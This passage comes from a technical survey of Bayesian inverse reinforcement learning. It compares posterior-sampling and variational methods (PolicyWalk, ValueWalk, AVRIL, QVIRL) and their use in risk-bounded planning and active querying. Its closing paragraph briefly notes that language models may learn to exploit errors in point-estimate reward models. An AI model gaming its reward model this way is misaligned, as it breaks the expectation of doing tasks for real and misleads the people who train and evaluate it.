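and the guaranteed number of steps is proportional to $F^2$. (With the normaliser, the interval can be twice as long, but it is still constant.) For $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, $F^2$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. Reducing $c$ to 0.05 brings $F^2$ down to 7.4, but then no reward can become more than 2.7 times as plausible as another, whatever the demonstrator does.

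The factor $F$ must grow with the size of the problem for the posterior to be informative. For example, if the demonstrations halve the plausible range of each reward in a problem with 100 states, the posterior density is $2^{100} \approx 10^{30}$ times the prior density. The theorem keeps $F$ fixed as $N$ grows, so it covers large problems only if the demonstrations provide very little information about most of the rewards.

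Scaling the rewards back up afterwards, as Ramachandran and Amir suggest, does not restore the lost information, because it gives the posterior for full-sized rewards and a demonstrator with rationality coefficient $\beta/N$.

At the fork, with $\beta = 1$ and uniform priors from −1 to 1, the probability that going right has the higher reward is 17% after four left turns and one right turn. If the fork is part of a problem with 100 states and $R_{\max} = 1/100$, the probability is 49.5%, and multiplying every sample by 100 doesn't change it. The mean reward is still higher for going left, so in this example the learner would choose the correct policy if it knew the mean exactly. But multiplying the samples scales the sampling noise along with the mean. With the smaller $R_{\max}$, getting the sign of the mean difference right with about 97% confidence takes about 27,000 independent samples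 instead of a handful.

Chan and van der Schaar object that the $N^2$ growth soon makes the bound vacuous, and that the theorem does not apply to infinite state spaces. The restriction on $R_{\max}$ seems the more serious problem, since $N^2$ is only 10,000 for 100 states. PolicyWalk may still converge quickly on a particular problem, but the user has to check this, for example by comparing chains started from different points.

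### Fewer states, borrowed likelihoods and parallel chains

How and Michini (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, judged the original algorithm too inefficient for even moderately large problems. They concentrated the inference on states similar to those the demonstrator had visited. When the demonstrations covered a small part of a large state space, their method converged substantially faster and found solutions of the same quality. It saves computation by spending less effort on states the demonstrator never visited, which are also where the reward is most uncertain.

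A learner can avoid planning if it has data from other tasks whose rewards are known. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) estimate the likelihood by kernel density estimation, which predicts behaviour under a candidate reward $R$ from what demonstrators with similar rewards did. The prediction is an average over the training tasks, with task $j$ weighted in proportion to $\exp(-\lVert R - R_j\rVert^2/2h^2)$, where $R_j$ is the task's reward and $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $R_j$ gets farther from $R$. They prove that, with unlimited data and training rewards that cover the reward space, the posterior concentrates on rewards that predict the demonstrator's behaviour correctly.

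Covering the reward space with training tasks is difficult. In a 5×5 gridworld with 25 separate rewards and three training tasks, the estimated reward was wrong in some states. This happens because the squared length of $R$ cancels from the weights after normalisation, so they depend on $R$ only through its inner products with the differences between training rewards. With three training rewards, the likelihood can therefore vary in only two of the 25 dimensions, and the prior alone determines the rest. Mandyam and colleagues recommend describing the reward with a few features instead of a separate value for each state. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with three reward weights and four training tasks, their method generally needed fewer demonstrations than the alternatives they tested.

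Splitting the sampling across processors saves time but can make the results less accurate. Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the trajectories in their two-type grouping problem among several workers. Eight workers ran 4.79 times as fast as one, but the adjusted Rand index fell from 0.80 to 0.14. It fell because each worker updates its own copy of the reward weights, and the program treats copies that differ by more than $10^{-6}$ as different groups. They propose letting a single process update the weights, which would prevent the copies from diverging.

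### ValueWalk

Planning is slow in one direction only. Computing action values from a reward requires many sweeps of the Bellman equation, but computing the reward from the action values requires a single step:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

For instance, if an action has value 5 and leads to a state whose best action has value 4, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ its reward is $5 - 3.6 = 1.4$. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) therefore samples action values instead of rewards. For each proposal, its ValueWalk algorithm computes the likelihood from the action values, uses the Bellman equation to compute the reward, and evaluates the prior at that reward.

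The change of variables needs a correction, because equal volumes in the space of action values do not correspond to equal volumes in the space of rewards. If $\bar P$ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the best policy, the prior density of the action values is

$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(R)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P)$$

Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples, but this cannot be true in general. Suppose an agent can stay in a state or leave and end the episode. The determinant is 1 if leaving is better and $1-\gamma$ if staying is better. When $\gamma = 0.9$, a sampler that omits the determinant would give rewards that favour staying ten times too much weight relative to those that favour leaving.

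Because the calculation no longer contains a planning loop, its gradient is easy to compute. ValueWalk uses this gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current sample as a ball on a surface whose valleys are the probable values. The method gives the ball a random push and follows its path, so the next proposal can be far from the current sample and still be plausible.

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a version of PolicyWalk that also uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives the seconds of computing time per effective sample, where the number of effective samples is the number drawn, reduced to account for the correlation between successive samples.

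| States | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PolicyWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 36 | 0.71 | 4.18 | 9.00 |
| 144 | 0.77 | 18.44 | 246.43 |

On a gridworld with 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk, so a thousand effective samples would take 13 minutes instead of almost three days. Better proposals account for a factor of about 13, and working with action values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. On the smallest grid, the two algorithms produced matching posteriors, so the speedup there does not come from sampling a different distribution. But the comparison covers only three sizes of one simple gridworld.

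The samples also show features of the posterior's shape that a simpler summary would miss. In the nine-state grid, the demonstrator heads for a corner where the episode ends. The true reward there is 10, but the posterior also allows mildly negative values, because the demonstrator might be escaping from somewhere worse. The samples show that the corner's reward can be negative only if the rewards elsewhere are negative too.

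For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that gives the action values and evaluates the prior at selected points. This version samples only an approximate posterior because it drops the determinant and, in the experiments, estimates each average over next states from the single recorded next state. On three standard control tasks, it reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, the fastest Bayesian method at the time. However, it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

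### AVRIL

AVRIL owes its speed to variational inference, which turns sampling into optimisation. The learner chooses a simple family of distributions $q_\phi(R)$, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters $\phi$ until $q_\phi$ is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q_\phi(R) - \log P(R \mid D)$ under $q_\phi$. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives

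$$\log P(D) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi \,\|\, P(R \mid D)\big) = E_{q_\phi}\big[\log P(D \mid R)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi \,\|\, P(R)\big)$$

Since $P(D)$ does not depend on $\phi$, maximising the right-hand side brings $q_\phi$ as close to the posterior as the family allows. The right-hand side increases as $q_\phi$ explains the demonstrations better and decreases as $q_\phi$ moves away from the prior. But computing the first term still requires the optimal action values for every reward drawn from $q_\phi$, and the optimiser would also have to differentiate through the planning.

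Chan and van der Schaar avoid this by training two networks together. A reward network produces a mean and a variance for each reward, and a critic $Q_\theta$ produces action values. The learner maximises the following sum over the recorded steps, each with its next state $s'$ and next action $a'$:

$$\sum_D \Big[ \log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a)) \,\|\, P(R(s,a))\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big) \Big]$$

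The first term makes the critic predict the demonstrator's actions. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third connects the two networks. It is large when the reward network assigns high probability to $Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$, the reward implied by the critic's values. This term enforces the Bellman equation as a soft constraint, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

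A single critic can represent the consequences of only one reward function. Suppose a posterior gives equal probability to two reward functions that could explain a demonstrator's behaviour. One assigns a reward of 10 to place A and 0 to place B, and the other does the reverse. Each has its own action values, but the critic can represent only one set, which implies a single reward for each step. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that the construction is "theoretically suspect" for this reason.

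The variance that AVRIL reports is therefore not a measure of what the data leave open. Suppose that each reward has its own mean and variance $v$, that the prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the critic's implied reward is 0. The part of the objective that depends on the variance is then

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-\lambda)\log v - v\big]$$

which is highest at $v = 1-\lambda$. With a small $\lambda$, the reward distribution is almost the prior. With a $\lambda$ of 1 or more, the best variance is zero. An implied reward far from the prior mean changes the result, but the number of demonstrations does not, because each recorded step adds all three terms. The exact posterior gets narrower as evidence accumulates.

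Bajgar and colleagues observed this behaviour in the 2026 paper that introduces QVIRL. In a nine-state grid with $\lambda = 0.2$, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states, while MCMC samples gave values between 40 and 64. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 collapsed nearly all the distributions to points, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially restored the prior. The collapse starts well below $\lambda = 1$, perhaps because they applied the Bellman term to all five actions in each state. If they applied the prior term only once per state, the threshold is $1/5$.

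The original evidence for AVRIL does not conflict with this. Chan and van der Schaar show a gridworld in which the standard deviation is low where the demonstrator went and high elsewhere. The formula above predicts a similar map, since visited states lose a share of their variance and the objective has no terms for the others. They also trained AVRIL on intensive-care records to predict when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator, with or without antibiotics, and it was the most accurate of the methods they compared. This is a good result for the critic, but the doctors' true reward is unknown, so the test cannot show whether the uncertainty was right. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried using AVRIL to decide which demonstrations to request, found its uncertainty estimates unreliable, and used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

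### QVIRL

QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, combines the speed of variational inference with ValueWalk's focus on action values. It fits a Gaussian distribution over the optimal action values instead of a single critic. For each state-action pair, a neural network produces a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding (a short list of numbers that represents the pair). Pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated values.

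These correlations matter because behaviour reveals differences between action values, not their level. After the five choices at the fork, each of the two rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.82, and their difference had a standard deviation of 0.85. Using only the two separate distributions and assuming independence would give 1.17 for the difference, losing much of what the choices revealed.

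To get a distribution over rewards, QVIRL has to put its Gaussian through the Bellman step, which contains a maximum over the next actions. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. In 1961, Charles Clark found exact formulas for the mean and variance of the maximum of two. If the variables have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and their difference has standard deviation $\omega$, then with $\nu = (\mu_1-\mu_2)/\omega$

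$$E[\max] = \mu_1 \Phi(\nu) + \mu_2 \Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. Clark's method replaces the maximum of the first two actions with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, compares this with the third action, and so on.

The approximation is often very good. For two independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, the maximum has a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682. With a third such value, the approximate mean is 0.848 and the exact mean is 0.846. A simpler option is to use the distribution of the action with the highest mean. This works when one action is clearly best, but in the two-value example it gives a mean of 0 instead of 0.564, which overestimates the reward of the preceding action by about half a unit when $\gamma = 0.9$.

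Once the value of the next state, $V(s')$, has a Gaussian distribution, so does the reward. If the action always leads to the same next state, the mean and variance are

$$\mu_R = \mu_Q - \gamma \mu_V, \qquad \sigma_R^2 = \sigma_Q^2 - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V) + \gamma^2 \sigma_V^2$$

Suppose that $Q$ has mean 1 and variance 1, and that the next state has the two independent actions above. The reward then has a mean of 0.49. Its standard deviation is 1.25 if $Q$ and $V$ are uncorrelated, but only 0.54 if their covariance is 0.7. If there are several possible next states, the formulas average over them.

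The training objective has two terms, the fit to the demonstrations and the KL divergence between the reward distribution and the prior. QVIRL computes the fit by averaging the Boltzmann probability of each recorded action over the uncertain action values, using a formula that shrinks each gap between action values according to its uncertainty. For example, with $\beta = 1$, a gap of exactly 1 gives the better action a probability of 73%, while a gap with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 gives it 66%.

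Bajgar and colleagues describe this objective as similar to the standard variational one, but QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability, while the standard objective averages the logarithm. This difference can have a large effect. Suppose the agent at the fork goes left 50 times and right 50 times. Any distribution of the reward difference that is symmetric around zero gives each direction an average probability of one half, however wide it is. The prior therefore fits the data as well as any distribution can, and it has no KL penalty. QVIRL's objective is highest when the learner keeps the prior, which has a standard deviation of 1.41, although the exact posterior's is about 0.2. So the printed objective can fail to reduce uncertainty when a demonstrator faces the same choice many times and chooses differently. The error is small when the demonstrations rarely revisit a state.

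### Accuracy on 100 gridworlds

The main test of QVIRL's posterior used the 100 random 8×8 gridworlds described earlier. Bajgar and colleagues drew 5,000 samples per gridworld with ValueWalk and treated them as the true posterior. They gave AVRIL the transition law, which the original version does not use, and chose its $\lambda$ to best match ValueWalk on ten other gridworlds.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
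|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

QVIRL's 90% credible intervals contained the true reward 90.1% of the time and AVRIL's only 52.1%, so AVRIL is badly overconfident. QVIRL's result is less impressive than it looks, because Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the same Gaussian they used as the prior. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also achieve 90% coverage. If the prior's standard deviation is 3, as the log densities suggest, this learner would have an average log density of about −2.52, close to the −2.43 of the reference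 samples. Twenty-five choices in a world of 64 states provide little information about most of the rewards.

The two distances in the table compare the methods directly with ValueWalk. The first is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability along the reward axis to turn one distribution into the other. By this measure, QVIRL is much closer to ValueWalk than AVRIL is. The second is the total variation distance between the predicted action probabilities, where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. Here QVIRL is only slightly better, and an error of 0.21 is not negligible.

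The policies are better evidence that QVIRL learns something useful. On the scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one scores 100, planning for QVIRL's mean reward scored 70.8, against 75.4 for ValueWalk's mean reward and −22.2 for AVRIL's. The remaining gap may come partly from the Gaussian shape. In the nine-state grid, many of the exact reward distributions were skewed, and QVIRL matched their means and variances only roughly.

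### Atari from raw pixels

QVIRL also scales well. Outside Atari, each training run took between 2 and 15 minutes on a single processor core. For Atari, Bajgar and colleagues trained it on screen images, which took about 90 minutes on one graphics card for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. They compared it with AVRIL, behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly, and IQ-Learn, a point-estimate method that learns a single soft action-value function. The table gives each method's average score and the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions in recordings not used for training.

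| Method | Pong, score | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, score | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

AVRIL's Pong score varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 9.7. QVIRL's scores matched IQ-Learn's to within the margin of error, but QVIRL predicted the demonstrator's actions much better than the other methods did. This is partly because QVIRL averages over its uncertainty, which keeps it from giving near-zero probability to actions the demonstrator then takes. The other methods each used a single set of values or action scores.

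These games have no reference posterior, so the experiment cannot show whether QVIRL's uncertainty about the reward is accurate. The prior also had to be designed partly by hand. It uses patch-by-patch image comparisons and movement between frames, with different weights for each game, and a hand-written description of each action. For larger problems, QVIRL also needs a coefficient for the strength of the KL term, because the network trains on small batches and Bayes' rule no longer fixes the balance between the prior and the demonstrations. This coefficient affects how uncertain the learner is, and its value is hard to check without a reference posterior.

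## What the distribution over rewards is used for

A learner that only has to maximize expected return can plan with the posterior mean reward. The rest of the distribution matters when a decision depends on how much the plausible rewards differ. This happens when the learner must limit how bad the outcome could be, and when it can request more data and must choose which would help.

### Bounding the loss of a policy

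Brown and Niekum, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that learns to help patients out of bed by watching people do it. The hospital would want to know in advance how much worse the robot's policy might be than the best one. Under a reward $R$, the loss of policy $\pi$ is $V^*(R) - V^\pi(R)$, so its average loss over the posterior is $E[V^*(R)] - V^\pi(\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the posterior mean reward. This mean is enough to compute the second term but not the first, because the best policy changes with the reward.

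The method computes the policy's loss under each reward sampled from the posterior and sorts the results. The 0.95 value at risk is the loss that the policy exceeds with a posterior probability of 5%. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss is an estimate of this value, but the method reports the 961st to allow for sampling error with 95% confidence. This margin assumes independent samples, although MCMC samples are correlated. It also doesn't account for mistakes in the prior or the likelihood. Since multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every loss by ten, the method fixes the scale by making the absolute values of the reward weights sum to one.

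They tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 grids with eight types of terrain. The 0.95 bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials. An older guarantee by Syed and Schapire gave bounds of 143 and 48 for the same numbers of demonstrations, which are uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10 in these grids. The older guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the Bayesian bound after one. But the Bayesian bound depends on a prior, unlike the older guarantee, and they drew the true rewards for the test from a distribution similar to that prior.

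The bound also depends on $\beta$. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bounds were accurate for assumed values of $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10. A value of 50 overstated the demonstrator's reliability, and the bound was often below the true loss.

In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum used the bound to rank three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. They compared it with a worst-case bound, which uses the least favourable reward and depends only on how often each policy and the demonstrator are in each lane or in a collision.

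| Policy | Collisions | 0.95 bound on loss | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, because the demonstrator changed lanes at random and the safe driver prefers one lane. The Bayesian bound gets the order right. However, the experiment didn't rank the drivers by return under the posterior mean reward, which might have given the same order without using the tail of the distribution.

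### Planning for the worst rewards

Finding the policy that minimises value at risk is NP-hard, and value at risk does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond the chosen percentile are. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) therefore uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst few per cent of rewards in the posterior.

Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally probable rewards. A shortcut returns 10 under nine of them and −20 under the tenth, while a detour returns 5 under all ten. The shortcut has the higher expected return, 7 against 5, but its CVaR over the worst 10% is −20. BROIL maximises $\lambda$ times the expected return plus $1-\lambda$ times the CVaR, where the user picks $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Here it takes the shortcut only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.93.

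For the worst fraction $q$ of rewards, the CVaR of the return $X$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q[X] = \max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{q}\,E\big[\max(0,\, \sigma - X)\big]\Big)$$

A policy's return under each sampled reward is linear in its expected discounted visits, so this formula turns the problem into a linear program. A laptop can solve it for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

The resulting policy may be random. Suppose two rewards are equally probable. One action returns 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, and the other action does the reverse. Either action alone might return 0, but choosing between them by coin toss returns 0.5 on average under both rewards. The policy is also random in a factory example, where leaving an ageing machine alone usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal. The policy that minimises mean cost never replaces parts. The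 policy that optimises only CVaR sometimes replaces them in the two middle stages of ageing and always does in the last. The CVaR policy depends on the worst 1% of 2,000 sampled rewards, so about 20 samples determine how cautious it is.

The action that maximises the CVaR of the return can also depend on parts of the reward that behaviour never reveals, a problem that expected return avoids. Suppose two rewards are equally probable. Action $a$ returns 1 under the first and 0 under the second, while action $b$ returns 0 and 2. Adding 5 to both returns under the second reward changes no behaviour, but both actions then return less under the first reward, so a learner planning for the worst case chooses $a$. If we add 5 under the first reward instead, the learner chooses $b$, whereas expected return favours $b$ in both cases.

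Measuring each return relative to that of a fixed policy under the same reward solves this, because the added constant cancels. One version of BROIL does this by subtracting the demonstrator's return.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik compare both versions with MaxEnt IRL on a small gridworld of their own design. In the only demonstration, the demonstrator walks to the exit over white cells and around red ones. This shows that red is worse than white, but not by how much. The demonstration also doesn't cover the top right corner, where the shortest route to the exit crosses red cells. The policy for the mean reward takes that route. At its most cautious, the version that subtracts the demonstrator's return avoids red cells. The version based on plain return crosses one red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward, which would add up over a long walk. MaxEnt IRL produces a stochastic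 policy that sometimes crosses red cells and sometimes moves away from the exit.

Both versions of BROIL clearly outperformed MaxEnt IRL, but the comparison favours BROIL. The scores are expected return and CVaR over the same posterior samples that BROIL used for optimisation, so no other policy could have beaten it on whichever combination of the two it maximised. MaxEnt IRL was also evaluated using its own stochastic policy, and computing the optimal policy for its inferred reward would have removed the randomness.

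### What caution gained in 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues ran a larger test on the 100 random gridworlds they used to evaluate QVIRL. For each posterior, they computed one policy that maximises the expected return and another that maximises the CVaR over the worst 10% of rewards. The table gives average scores with standard errors, on the scale where a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 100 under the true reward. The last two columns use ValueWalk's samples as the posterior.

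| Policy | True reward | Expected return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |

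Optimising CVaR with ValueWalk's posterior raised CVaR by 2.2 points and lowered expected return by 4.4. With QVIRL's posterior, CVaR rose by 0.7 points and expected return fell by 16.8. If the compared results were independent, the standard errors of the two CVaR gains would be about 3.6 and 4.8, which are larger than the gains. The policies ran in the same gridworlds, so the standard errors of the paired differences are probably smaller, but the paper doesn't report them.

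I think ValueWalk's small gain is real, because its CVaR policy directly maximises the quantity in the last column. For QVIRL, caution was not worthwhile, because the loss of expected return is more than three times its standard error and the cautious policy also did worse under the true reward.

Planning for the mean reward already avoids most of the danger. The policy that is optimal for the true reward has a CVaR of −4.1, compared with 59.9 for ValueWalk's mean policy. If the demonstrations give no information about a cell, its expected reward is −1, the prior mean, so a learner planning for the mean avoids it if it knows of something better. Caution would probably help more when costs are usually low and occasionally enormous, as in the factory example, than it does with the Gaussian rewards used here.

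The quality of the posterior mattered more than the choice of objective. ValueWalk's mean policy has a CVaR 10.9 points higher than QVIRL's, five times the gain from optimising CVaR with ValueWalk's own samples. AVRIL, whose posterior is poor, benefited most from optimising CVaR. The paper says that this lowered expected return for all methods, but AVRIL's expected return rose from 5.4 to 27.1, perhaps because caution kept the learner from relying on bad estimates.

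### Which demonstration to ask for

Another demonstration is useful only if it could change what the learner believes or does. A simple rule is to ask for demonstrations in situations where the demonstrator's actions are hard to predict. Kweon and colleagues proposed a version of this rule in 2023, but actions can be hard to predict just because several are equally good. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the problem with a gridworld that contains a jail, a cell the agent can never leave. All actions there are equivalent, so a learner following the rule asks about the jail every time and learns nothing.

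In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) query the demonstrator about states where the learner's policy might do badly. For each state, their ActiveVaR method computes the 0.95 value at risk of the loss from following the current MAP policy from that state. It asks the demonstrator for the right action in the state with the highest value at risk, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the value at risk is below a chosen threshold in every state.

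In 8×8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than a rule based on the entropy of the demonstrator's predicted actions. Another experiment used a different kind of query, in which the robot shows a short trajectory and a person marks the good and bad parts. An older method that maximises information gain learned more from each of these queries, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

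Value at risk can select the wrong state to query, because the loss from a state may come from a later decision. Suppose state $s$ leads to one of two forks with equal probability. At each fork, there is a 4% probability that the learner's policy loses 10, and the two mistakes never occur under the same reward. The 0.95 value at risk is then zero at both forks. From $s$, there is an 8% probability that the expected loss is 5 before discounting, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value at risk is 4.5. ActiveVaR therefore queries the correct action in $s$, even if only one action there is sensible.

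Information gain measures how much the answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward. Suppose two rewards are equally probable. In one state, both imply that the demonstrator goes left half of the time. In another, the first reward implies a 90% chance of going left and the second a 10% chance. The learner predicts a 50% chance of going left in both states, so a rule based on unpredictability ranks them equally. But the answer provides no information in the first state and about 0.53 bits in the second.

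*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* uses information gain in two ways to choose demonstrations. Reward-EIG selects the demonstration expected to reveal most about the reward, which suits a scientist studying an animal's motives. PAC-EIG selects the one expected to reveal most about the mistakes in the learner's policy. It measures information about whether each alternative action in each state is no better than the policy's choice, better by less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, or better by at least that much. A policy that loses less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ in every state loses less than $\varepsilon$ in total. The aim is a policy whose total loss is below $\varepsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$.

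The paper proves that PAC-EIG reaches this aim after a finite expected number of queries. As long as no policy meets the condition, at least one state offers a minimum amount of information,

$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|A|^2\,(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must run out. This was the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes, but the bound is extremely loose. With 100 states, five actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 4$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it allows about nine trillion queries.

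In practice the learner needed far fewer queries. On random 10×10 gridworlds with two possible starting states, a weighted version of PAC-EIG met the condition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ after about 50 queries. This version gives more weight to mistakes in states that the policy visits often. The plain version, for which the paper proves the theorem, did about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR. On 8×8 gridworlds where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the methods based on information gain. The weighted version's advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring parts of the environment that the policy rarely reaches.

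Bajgar and colleagues tested whether QVIRL's approximate posterior is good enough for choosing queries. In gridworlds with up to 30 queries, it did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. They also used QVIRL in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing with continuous states. The learner started with one trajectory and could query ten-step demonstrations from any of 100 candidate states. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR both did much better than choosing a state at random. The experiment had no other baseline, so a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation, such as the disagreement between several point estimates, might have worked just as well.

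### Choosing an environment

Asking about more states in one environment can't reveal what the demonstrator would do if the environment were different. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner change the environment before each demonstration. It picks the transition law $T$ that solves

$$\max_T \min_\pi\; E_R\big[V^*_T(R) - V^\pi_T(R)\big]$$

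where the expectation is over the posterior. Planning for the mean reward solves the inner problem. The outer one then finds the environment where this policy is expected to lose most compared with an agent that knows the reward.

Suppose the reward is equally likely to be 1 at place A and 0 at place B, or the reverse, and the agent can visit only one. If a wall blocks B, the agent goes to A under either reward, so the expected loss from not knowing the reward is zero. If both places are open, an agent that knows the reward gets 1, while the learner gets 0.5 on average. The learner therefore opens both and watches which one the demonstrator chooses. It never blocks both places, because knowing the reward would not help an agent there.

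In a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, this method found all three goals after three rounds. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found out about the others. The learner also missed some goals when walls were added at random, partly because random walls could make the maze unsolvable.

For continuous control, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the posterior with a set of point estimates from adversarial IRL, one for each environment seen so far. The table shows scores in new environments, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 100. Every method used 50 demonstrations.

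| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Averaged over the four tasks, varying the environment at random added 14 points and choosing it deliberately added another 6. The deliberate choice helped only in the maze and Swimmer. Since these learners had no true posterior, the results support acting on disagreement between plausible rewards but don't show that the learner has to compute that disagreement by Bayes' rule.

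### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

Instead of demonstrating a task, a person can look at two recorded trajectories and say which is better. Brown, Coleman and colleagues built their 2020 method, Bayesian REX, on such judgements. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along a trajectory $\tau$, the probability of preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_1))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_1)) + \exp(\beta R(\tau_2))}$$

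This is the Boltzmann formula with total rewards in place of action values. A total reward is a sum over steps that have already happened, so the learner doesn't need to solve a planning problem to compute it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner can add up each trajectory's features once, then evaluate each candidate reward with a single weighted sum per trajectory. Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to produce the features and then samples only the weights of the last layer. This makes sampling fast, but the posterior doesn't include uncertainty about the features.

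A demonstrated action is evidence that it was better than every alternative, given what the demonstrator expected to happen next, so interpreting it requires the demonstrator's transition law and discount factor. Interpreting a preference between two trajectories requires neither, but the preference provides no direct evidence about trajectories the person did not see. Preferences can also cover behaviour that a competent demonstrator would never show. For instance, someone who compares two car crashes provides information about how bad each one is.

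### Uncertain reward models for language models

Developers use the same formula to train language models. A reward model scores each response to a prompt, and developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Most reward models are point estimates, and the language model may learn to exploit their errors.

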